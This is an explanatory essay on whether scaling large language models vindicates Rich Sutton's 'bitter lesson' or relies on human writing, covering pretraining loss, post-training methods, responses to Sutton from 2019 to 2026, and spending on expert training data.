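# Is Scaling Language Models the Bitter Lesson or a Shortcut Through Human Data?

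## What does the bitter lesson say, and how are language models trained?

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that take advantage of growing computing power beat, in the long run, methods that rely on what researchers already know about a problem. Rich Sutton (2019) made this claim in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, did much to develop reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain more reward.

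Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting enormous quantities of text that comes directly or indirectly from people. The models grew far more capable as developers spent more computation on them, and many researchers took this as proof of Sutton's claim. Others, including Sutton himself, answered that the ability comes from the human writing. The Tech (2026), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's student newspaper, reported that he regards large-scale training of this kind as a "dead end" for superintelligence. Judging between these views requires knowing what Sutton wrote in 2019 and what people put into a language model at each stage of its training.

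### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this trend as a generalization of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten. Yet researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them will stay the same. Under that assumption, one of the few ways to improve a program is to add what people know about the task, so they add it. A little after a typical project ends, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake methods built on expert knowledge.

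Sutton supports this with four historical examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by using special hardware to search deeply through huge numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on programs that drew on human understanding of the game. According to Sutton, they "were not good losers" and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people do not play chess that way.

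Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, and Sutton judges that this effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once someone applied search at scale. Learning mattered here too. A program that plays against itself can learn a value function, an estimate of how good each position is, without anyone telling it what a good position looks like. (DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional, did also learn from human games.)

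The third case is speech recognition. In the 1970s the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that did far more computation. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation, together with "learning on huge training sets". The last case is computer vision, where researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Modern neural networks use only convolution, which applies the same small filter at every place in the image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image make no difference.

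Sutton sees the same pattern in these cases. Researchers build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the less successful approach.

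Sutton's second point is that people's ideas of space, objects, symmetry and other agents reflect a world of endless complexity, and he thinks it hopeless to write them down in some simple form. He therefore advises researchers to build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can find and capture this complexity. A chess programmer following this advice would give the program a way to find out which openings are sound, rather than a list of them. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, because they seem to him to keep improving however much computation becomes available.

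### What Sutton did not claim

Sutton supports his argument with historical cases that he selected. He doesn't count the cases in which hand-built knowledge performed better, give a formula relating computation to performance, or estimate how long "the long run" is. A researcher with three years of funding could accept the whole essay and still build human knowledge into a system, since Sutton acknowledges that doing so helps at first.

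Sutton writes near the beginning of the essay that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to. Time a researcher spends on one is not spent on the other, people become attached to an approach, and expert knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he said that prior knowledge and learning ought to be friends. He also argued that researchers still need clever algorithms, provided that the algorithms improve with more computation. The computer vision example already supports this, because convolution is a human design that survived.

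The essay does not mention language models. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he had written versions of it at least a year earlier, and that he was responding to decades of experience, above all with symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence from explicit facts and rules. Applying the lesson to a system that learns from the web therefore extends it, and the essay's wording leaves unclear how it should apply.

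Sutton criticizes knowledge that researchers write into their methods, such as rules about phonemes or theories about chess. He praises speech recognizers that learn from vast collections of recordings, which contain little of that knowledge. But people spoke the sentences in those recordings, and other people typed out the words. Vision systems likewise learned from photographs that people had taken and labeled. In board games, a program can generate its own data from the rules, by search or by playing itself, so it isn't limited by the number of human games available. All four cases count against hand-built knowledge, but they differ in whether they need human data.

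At the end of the essay, Sutton calls for agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on an encyclopedia contains a great deal of what people have discovered, although nobody programmed those facts into it. Critics of language models can therefore cite this ending, just as admirers can cite the passage on speech. Sutton himself has since said, in the same interview, that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

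### How a model learns to predict text

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", their toy model with a four-word vocabulary gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the computer picks a word at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It answers a question the same way, by continuing the text of the question.

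Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the making of six models. Five of them share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest, meant for phones, has a vocabulary of 64,256, so it splits the same text into more tokens. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network that turn a text into probabilities. Training means finding good values for these parameters.

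For that, the developer needs a measure of error, the loss. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss for a whole text of T tokens is the average:

L = (1/T) × [−log p(token 1) − log p(token 2) − … − log p(token T)]

where each p is the model's probability for the true token, given all the tokens before it. Take the three-word text "birds eat seeds", with each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the following probabilities.

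| Text so far | True next word | Probability p | −log p (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | birds | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| birds | eat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| birds eat | seeds | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average loss is 2.53. If the model gave the true word a probability of 1, the loss for that word would be zero, and the loss rises steeply as that probability approaches zero. The computer then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the average loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the probability of "eat" rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the average falls to 2.30. Developers repeat such steps over trillions of tokens.

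During this training, the model predicts each word from the true text so far, not from its own earlier predictions. If it predicts "sing" after "birds" when the actual next word is "eat", its next prediction still starts from "birds eat". Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing.

The method needs no one to annotate the data, since the text itself contains the right answers. In the K2 Team's phrase, "each token is a label for the context before it". A person usually wrote that token, so the labels are human work that existed before the training. Such training is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce what people said or did. The loss measures agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true, and Jurafsky and Martin observe that nothing in the algorithm enforces correctness. But knowledge lowers the loss wherever it helps prediction. One of Jurafsky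 and Martin's examples is "The square root of 4 is", where the next word is easy to predict for a model that has picked up some arithmetic and hard for one that has only learned which words are common.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies this loss to as much usable text as the developer can collect. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every step of training a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, including pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion. That model's natural text comes from web crawls and from sources such as Wikipedia, patents, court documents and scientific papers. People supply the text, and developers also decide which of it is worth training on. Jurafsky and Martin describe automatic filters that score each document, often by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books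 and other sources that the filter's designers trust.

Some training text is synthetic, meaning that a model or a program produced it. The K2 Team's training data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. For the mathematical data, the team started with about 250 million problems and had two existing language models write solutions with their reasoning. The team did not check these against reference answers because it reasoned that most tokens in a solution are still useful when one step is wrong. People supplied the problems and the instructions, and contributed indirectly through the text that the two models had learned from.

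Both teams then train their models for a shorter phase with the same loss and more carefully chosen data, including long documents and worked reasoning. The first part of this phase uses 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3, and the whole phase uses about 1.9 trillion in K2-Horizon.

### Examples, preferences and checks

A pretrained model continues text, which isn't always helpful. Given a question, it may produce more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. All later training stages, together called post-training, change this behavior.

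Developers usually begin by training the model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of how to detect which texts a model has trained on, describes it as training on pairs of prompt and response with the same next-token loss as before. Since only the data change, this too is imitation. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments follow the Olmo 3 recipe, this stage uses 2.1 million examples. About 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot, and about 7,000 come from OpenAssistant, a project where volunteers wrote both sides of the conversation. People supply the requests and some of the answers, and other models write many of the remaining answers.

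*Post-training*, a set of Boston University lecture slides (Mueller and Gao, 2026), contrasts reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns through experience, with copying training data. In RL, the model writes its own answer and receives a number as its reward. Training then adjusts its parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. The model doesn't have to be shown the right answer, but training requires some way to produce the reward.

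In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Since they cannot rate the millions of answers that a model produces in training, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual formulation the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores therefore give an even chance, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. Once the reward model predicts human choices well, it scores new answers in place of the annotators. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Olmo 3's recipe uses about 150,000 pairs in this way. Developers can also have a model, rather than people, choose the better answer in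 each pair.

The newest of these methods, RL with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a fixed rule. For a math problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one; for a coding task, it runs tests on the code. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, divides the work between a generator, which produces attempts, and a trainer, which updates the model on them. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common method scores each attempt by subtracting that average from its reward, so the two correct ones get +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. The update then makes every token in the correct attempts somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones somewhat less likely.

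In its simplest form, RL again minimizes −log p for each token, now multiplied by the attempt's score. The tokens come from the model's own attempts instead of existing text, and their weight depends on the reward, whereas pretraining gives every token a weight of 1. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The Olmo developers therefore discarded problems that their model already solved too often.

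The K2 Team extended the method beyond single answers. In its RL stage, a model acts in an environment, which may be a search engine, a simulated user or a sandbox (a closed-off computer where it can safely run programs), and a verifier scores the outcome. The team trained separate versions of its largest model for five kinds of work, then merged them. People supply the tasks, the environments and the rules that define success, but they don't have to supply examples of how to succeed.

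A developer can leave out both the example answers and the preferences. Ettinger and colleagues did so with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a variant made by applying RL with verifiable rewards directly to the base model, which is the product of the text-prediction stages. The variant still makes its first attempts using what it learned from trillions of tokens of text. The text-prediction stages also took up most of the training time for the main 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, at about 47 days, compared with about nine for everything afterwards.

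## How did the essay become an argument for scaling language models?

The idea in *The Bitter Lesson* is older than the essay. In an endnote to *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton and two colleagues cite his 2016 talk, "The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning". In August 2026, an interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked Sutton why he had written the essay in 2019, when deep learning had already proved itself but the race to build larger language models had not begun. He answered that it "wasn't a particular response to the moment".

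The first people to reply weren't thinking mainly about language models either. They wrote about cars, physics and chess.

### The first objections

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, published a response in April 2019. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes its main point, that the "most fundamental lesson" of machine learning is the bias-variance tradeoff. A model that starts with few assumptions can fit many patterns, so it needs a lot of data to find the right one. Built-in assumptions rule out most of those patterns, so the model needs less data, but its predictions suffer if the assumptions are false. Welling argued that people have to fill gaps in the data with human knowledge, but need to build in little when data is plentiful. One of his examples was the self-driving car, which he thought needed some built-in understanding of physics.

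Welling adds to Sutton's argument the condition that cheap computation helps only if there is enough data. A Go program can generate that data by playing against itself, but a self-driving car can practice that way only in a simulator, which people have to build.

In undated notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen re-examined Sutton's first example, Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov. At its peak, Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. For example, if a pawn blocked a rook's file (column) but might capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the credit it would get for an unblocked file. Deep Blue's designers considered this rule critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen therefore counts Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expertise.

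Nielsen grants that later programs support Sutton. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess alone, with no hand-made features, and became better than any human player. But he guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

Nielsen also collected comments from scientists who had tried leaving human knowledge out. Kyle Cranmer, a high-energy physicist, gave the example of lattice field theory, which calculates the behavior of quantum fields on a grid of points. Cranmer reported that ordinary deep learning was almost hopeless there, but that it worked once researchers built in the symmetries of the problem. A symmetry is a change that leaves some property the same, as rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same. A network with that rule built in can apply what it learns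 from one orientation to all the others, instead of having to learn the rule from examples of molecules in many orientations. Cranmer suspected that the reduction in data and computation might even be exponential.

Danilo Rezende, a researcher at DeepMind, agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more in fields where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. He and Cranmer were describing their experience on Twitter, without measurements, and Cranmer put a question mark after "exponentially". Rezende's distinction is still useful because it puts language among the fields where Sutton's lesson applies more. Linguists have never managed to write down the full rules of English, let alone everything a person needs to know to follow a conversation.

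### What GPT-3 changed

Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses all its parameters on every token, and over 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Training took about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (3,640 petaflop/s-days).

Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted a language model to do a new task usually fine-tuned it on thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the task into the prompt. A user could write a few English phrases with their French translations, add one more English phrase, and let the model continue the text. The prompt could hold 10 to 100 examples for most tasks, and the model's parameters did not change.

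On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, it got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score set a record for models answering without lookup, including those fine-tuned for the task. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, and found that larger models usually gained more from the examples. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

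GPT-3 looked like an example of Sutton's lesson because little besides scale had changed since GPT-2. Brown and colleagues described their method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's. In November 2020, KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* credited GPT-3 with renewing attention to the essay and called scale the only major difference between the two models. It also reviewed critics who were not persuaded. Shimon Whiteson of Oxford and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both pointed to the human ingenuity in Sutton's examples, and the data scientist Katherine Bailey complained that researchers were mistaking test scores for the real goal of understanding intelligence.

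However, OpenAI had scaled up the training text along with the model, so comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 can't show how much of the improvement came from computation and how much from extra human writing. Brown and colleagues also left open, in a footnote, whether the model learns a new task from the examples in the prompt or recognizes one from its training.

### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen uses GPT-3 to make a general argument for scaling. He argues that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data. He contrasts this strong form of the hypothesis with a weaker one, which he attributes to DeepMind, that computation matters but people must still invent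 the parts of an intelligent system one by one.

To explain why predicting text should lead to intelligence, Branwen follows the loss, in bits per character, as training proceeds. This is the loss from the previous section with logarithms to base 2, averaged over characters instead of tokens. A model that gives two options equal probability has a loss of one bit.

| What the model has picked up | Approximate loss (bits per character) |
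|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | 5 |
| Words, spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Enough word order for some sentences to make sense | 2 |
| Text that sounds human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| Human performance at the same task | 0.7 |

The early improvements are large and need no understanding, while later ones are tiny. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that cannot connect the name with the pronoun has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss on the 73-character sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character. The remaining gap between a good model and a person consists of many such cases, some much harder. A model may predict that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or treat a dead character as alive. Branwen argues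 that to remove errors like these, the model has to represent what determines the text, such as physical causes, people's motives and the steps of a calculation.

Branwen expects a network to begin by memorizing. A short table of sums takes less room in a network than a general procedure for addition. But a web-sized collection of text contains far too many sums to store, so past some point the procedure takes less room and training favors it.

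Branwen wrote that this argument "never struck me as convincing". Learning the hard parts might take more text than exists, or the model might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen had also expected the returns from scale to be fading by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was larger than that, but its loss kept falling along the predicted curve, and it could learn tasks from a prompt although nobody had designed it to. The case for the hypothesis therefore rested largely on a trend that had continued so far.

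In the same essay, Branwen recast Sutton's lesson as "the harder and bigger, the better". He also called people "the cyanobacteria of AI", after the microbes that filled the early atmosphere with oxygen, because people constantly produce text and video that already contain logic and causality. This early case for scaling therefore relied on a vast supply of writing by people who already understood the world, as well as on computation. Critics later objected to this dependence on human writing.

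### A dissent from 2021, and how both sides fared

The blogger nost called the GPT-3 paper disappointing in 2020 and gave the fullest reasons a year later, in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). The post first sets out the enthusiasts' argument that developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data, perhaps until only the true randomness in text is left. On this view, a model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities, and ability would rise fast enough along the way for affordable increases in scale to matter. nost accepted all of this except the claim about speed. The argument has practical consequences if a noticeably smarter model needs ten times the compute, but not if it needs 10¹⁰⁰ times as much.

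GPT-3 was supposed to show that performance rises quickly with model size, and nost doubted that it did. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older model one five-hundredth its size. The published tests could not show whether GPT-3 was far more capable than prompting could reveal or the extra size had added little. nost also cited experiments on French-to-English translation by another blogger, janus. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all. The examples seemed mainly to clarify what the user wanted rather than teach GPT-3 to translate. A larger model's better score therefore reflects both skill at the task and skill at working out what the task is.

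From this, nost predicted that larger models would be very useful but "banal". They would make fewer mistakes but wouldn't become smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. Abstract reasoning would remain a relative weakness, and little would come of it. By November 2021 nost had added corrections and no longer fully endorsed the post. One correction concerned the claim that abilities improve gradually, with almost no sudden jumps. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed performance jumping on some tasks at around 100 billion parameters.

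The prediction about abstract reasoning has failed. Patel (2025) noted in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview, that by September 2025 a language model had earned a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result doesn't fully vindicate nost, whose forecast was about making the text predictor larger, because Patel offered it as an example of what RL on top of a language model can do.

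Branwen's record is better, with some misses. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), written two years after GPT-3, Branwen pointed out that several organizations had built their own versions and that researchers who once scoffed now called the result obvious. In notes added in 2025, Branwen says the most important error was expecting the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. The success of ChatGPT pushed them to do the opposite. Branwen had also expected continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, to arrive naturally with scale. Branwen maintains in the 2025 notes that research supports this, but concedes that developers do not use continual learning in practice.

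Even believers became more cautious about scale alone. In 2020 Branwen named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder, among the few people who truly accepted the scaling hypothesis. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever later expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do.

### From citation to slogan

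Meanwhile, researchers had begun to cite the essay as a reason to build large models. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) cites Sutton in its second sentence for the claim that simple designs beat more complicated ones when they have enough computation, data and parameters. Sutton had written about computation, and the paper added dataset size and parameter count.

Their own model, the Switch Transformer, is an odd illustration of the claim, because its design allows many more parameters without more computation per token. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters on every token. In some layers of a Switch Transformer, a small router calculates a probability for each of many sub-networks, called experts, and sends the token only to the one with the highest probability. In the main comparison, a version with 128 experts used the same amount of computation per token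 as T5-Base, a standard model. After 100,000 training steps, its loss was about 1.56, against 1.73 for T5-Base.

People had to design the router, a penalty that keeps it from overloading a few experts, and a rule about numerical precision without which a 32-expert version failed to train. Their ingenuity produced a better result from the same computation. Sutton would see no contradiction, since he approves of clever algorithms that scale. But the claim that simple designs beat complicated ones poorly describes what Fedus and colleagues did.

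DeepMind took the recipe beyond text with Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) modeled Gato on large language models and trained it on 604 tasks, turning words, button presses and joint movements into tokens for it to predict. Gato fits Sutton's preference for one general method over many specialized ones, but not his preference for learning by trial and error, because it learned to reproduce recorded actions. Branwen later wrote that the work on Gato ended when Google merged its AI laboratories and directed DeepMind to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

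Outside research papers, writers shortened the lesson and added data to it. *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* (2025), a blog post, describes it as the victory of enormous amounts of data and statistical analysis over rules. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* explains scaling as larger models, more data and more compute. By the summer of 2025 the phrase had also reached management writing. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), a blog post, discusses an article then circulating on LinkedIn in which the business scholar Ethan Mollick applied the lesson to the messy way companies organize their work.

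Investors turned the essay into a test for ideas. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital told Sutton that "bitter lesson pilled", meaning having accepted the lesson, might be the phrase she heard most in her meetings, where people ask whether an idea is pilled. The answer depends on which version of the lesson the person asking has in mind. In the same conversation, Huang's colleague Alfred Lin summed up Sutton's advice as scaling with computation "rather than scaling with data". Sutton replaced "data" with "human input". He has no objection to the large amount of data that a robot needs to learn by moving around.

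### What Sutton said before 2025

Sutton's doubts predate the interview that made them famous. In the Alberta Plan, a five-to-ten-year research program, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) tell researchers to heed the bitter lesson and give less weight to methods that do not scale with computing power. They name human insight into the problem and "human-labeled training sets" as two such methods. The draft dates from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

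That second phrase may not cover language models, since nobody annotates the text used in pretraining, but other parts of the plan conflict more clearly with how they are trained. Sutton and colleagues want agents to learn from ordinary experience at every moment of their lives, with no special training periods. They contrast this with current practice, which they describe as often focused on "offline learning, prepared training sets, human assistance". A language model that learns from a fixed collection of human text and then stops learning fits this description closely.

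After ChatGPT appeared, Sutton began to criticize language models by name. In June 2023, Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that he classed them as "Tool AI", which is powerful only when a person uses it. He wanted to build "Agent AI", which learns and adapts through its own experience. That September he joined Keen Technologies, a five-person company founded by the video-game programmer John Carmack. *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry 'groupthink'* (Snyder, 2023) quotes him describing himself "a little bit as a rebel". He complained that AI researchers were copying past successes, and he cited the infatuation with ChatGPT as an example. Sutton had left Google earlier that year after it closed DeepMind's Edmonton office, and Snyder writes that Google's growing focus on language models seemed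 to be part of the reason.

In April 2025, Sutton put the criticism in historical terms in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, written with David Silver, a former student of his who had led the work on AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton (2025) credit language models with sweeping generality but assign them to an "era of human data" that is about to end. They predict that the next generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience.

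### The interview of September 2025

On September 26, 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Sutton, who had received his Turing Award that year. Patel titled the episode "Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end" and subtitled it "LLMs aren't Bitter-Lesson-pilled".

Patel told Sutton that people had used his essay to justify scaling up language models, because these were the one way anyone had found to put huge amounts of compute into learning about the world. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they are a way of using massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, and said that if that happened, it would be another instance of the lesson.

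Sutton had already criticized training on human data and called language models mere tools, but applying "The Bitter Lesson" to them directly was new. He expected other systems to overtake them, as had happened to chess programs full of expert knowledge. His prediction was conditional, and he could not point to a system that had already done so. But people had cited him for five years to support building larger language models, so his disagreement was hard for them to ignore.

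People in the field replied, as did Patel's audience. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded in an essay. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) agreed with Sutton about the source of the models' success and brought the dispute to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In slides dated March 2026, Rogers quotes Sutton's answer to Patel and asks why developers also have to scale up the data if computation is the solution.

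Patel thought the two camps were closer than the title suggested. He told Sutton that supporters of language models also expect most future compute to go into learning from experience, and that they only want to start from a model already trained on internet text.

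## Does training on human text count as building in human knowledge?

Admirers and critics of language models agree that the models learn from an enormous amount of human work, but they disagree about whether it is the kind of human knowledge that Sutton warned researchers against building in. The work ranges from forum posts to corrections that lawyers are paid to write, and Sutton's warning applies to some of it more than to the rest.

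### What people contribute

By volume, nearly all of the human work is writing that people did for their own reasons. At about 1.3 tokens a word, one person writing 1,000 words a day would need more than 12 million years to write Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text.

The example answers and preference ratings that developers use in post-training contain far less text than the pretraining data. If the 2.1 million example answers in one version of the Olmo recipe averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 2 billion tokens, less than 0.04% of the pretraining text. But people shape this data deliberately. For example, someone decides what a good answer to a medical question looks like, then writes it, picks it from two candidates or tells another model how to produce it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the knowledge in a language model stays correct because people did a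 lot of post-training, made sure it was right and then froze the model.

### How developers choose the text

Developers train on only some of the data they can collect. They decide which sources to include and in what proportions, often by running data ablations, which are experiments that remove or change part of the training data to see what difference that part makes.

Suppose a developer wonders whether to double the share of mathematics in the training text. The developer trains two copies of a small model, with perhaps 1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens each, keeping the starting parameters and all other settings the same. The first copy trains on 80% web pages, 15% computer code and 5% mathematics, and the second on 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The developer then tests both copies on the same standard sets of questions, called benchmarks. Say the second copy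 gets 34% of the math problems right, compared with 30% for the first, but scores 58.8% on general knowledge, compared with 59.0%.

The developer must judge whether the gain is worth the loss. The loss may also be due to chance, and checking this takes more runs with different random starting values. If the developer chooses the new mix, it becomes the baseline for the next comparison. After many rounds, the developer uses the final mix for the full-sized model, hoping that what helped a small model will help a large one.

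Rogers sees the old habit of building in knowledge in how researchers choose training data. In symbolic AI, researchers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand. Rogers says they now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern, choosing them to raise scores on benchmarks they picked beforehand.

The comparison is only partly fair. Sutton wants the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". Ablations let researchers settle a question by experiment, whatever their theory of what a model ought to read, and a developer with ten times the compute can run ten times as many comparisons. But people still think of the mixes to try, and they wrote the benchmark questions. A mix tuned to those questions may do worse on tasks nobody thought to test.

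### Paying for expertise

In early 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, depended on about 40 contractors. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts.

This work has since become an industry. The Verge's *Feeding the machine*, published in December 2025, put AI companies' spending on training data at over $10 billion for that year, with about five companies paying the vast majority. The figure comes from rough estimates by investors and industry insiders, because no good statistics exist.

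Reports on individual suppliers are more precise. Mercor is a three-year-old company whose contractors teach AI models to give better answers. Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By August, it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

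Handshake, a competitor, started as a job site for college graduates. Hornstein and Weinberg reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training had risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

These figures don't fit together neatly. They imply that Mercor took in about $360 million in 2025, less than 4% of The Verge's total. ForkLog, an online news site, reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and on environments for RL, rising to $8 billion by 2030. If five companies had each spent $1 billion, they would have reached only half of The Verge's estimate. Either a lot of the money went elsewhere, for example to other kinds of data, or the estimate is too high. (Building environments takes human work too, and according to the research group Epoch AI, The Information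 reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year.)

The hourly rates show how specialized the work has become. Labelbox, another supplier, says about 20% of its contractors earn over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn more than $120, according to ForkLog. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys by October 2026.

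These experts are paid in large part to find a model's mistakes, which gets harder as models improve. One expert told Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, that he could come up with three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 failed, but that he found this harder with its successor, GPT-5. Even at the o3 pace, an expert earning $90 an hour for a 40-hour week would cost about $1,000 per usable task.

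One expert's experience is weak evidence, but it is consistent with rising rates and rising spending. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that as models grow more capable, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". He was announcing that his company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, so he has a financial interest in this claim. Sutton's lesson suggests the opposite, that human expertise matters less as computation grows.

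The spending shows that AI companies still need people, but it is a poor measure of how much of a model's ability comes from them. Some of the money pays for testing models rather than training them. The figures also mostly cover data that companies commission, while a model gets its broad knowledge from text that developers collected from the web.

### Brooks and the "sleight of hand"

In March 2019, about a week after *The Bitter Lesson* appeared, Rodney Brooks criticized it in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that machine learning had moved human knowledge elsewhere in AI rather than removing it.

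One of Brooks's examples is color constancy, which lets people see a stop sign as red at noon and at dusk, although the light that reaches their eyes is very different. He describes a vision network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He writes that no person would do that, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had not learned how the color of a pixel relates to the color of an object, and Brooks thought tens of millions of training images were too few to teach it.

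An engineer could correct for the lighting by adding a processing stage, or a company could collect a far larger set of images and have people label them. Sutton's lesson favors the second solution. Brooks calls this a "sleight of hand" because people would then be encoding what they want the system to learn in the labels, which is "just as much building knowledge in" as adding the extra stage.

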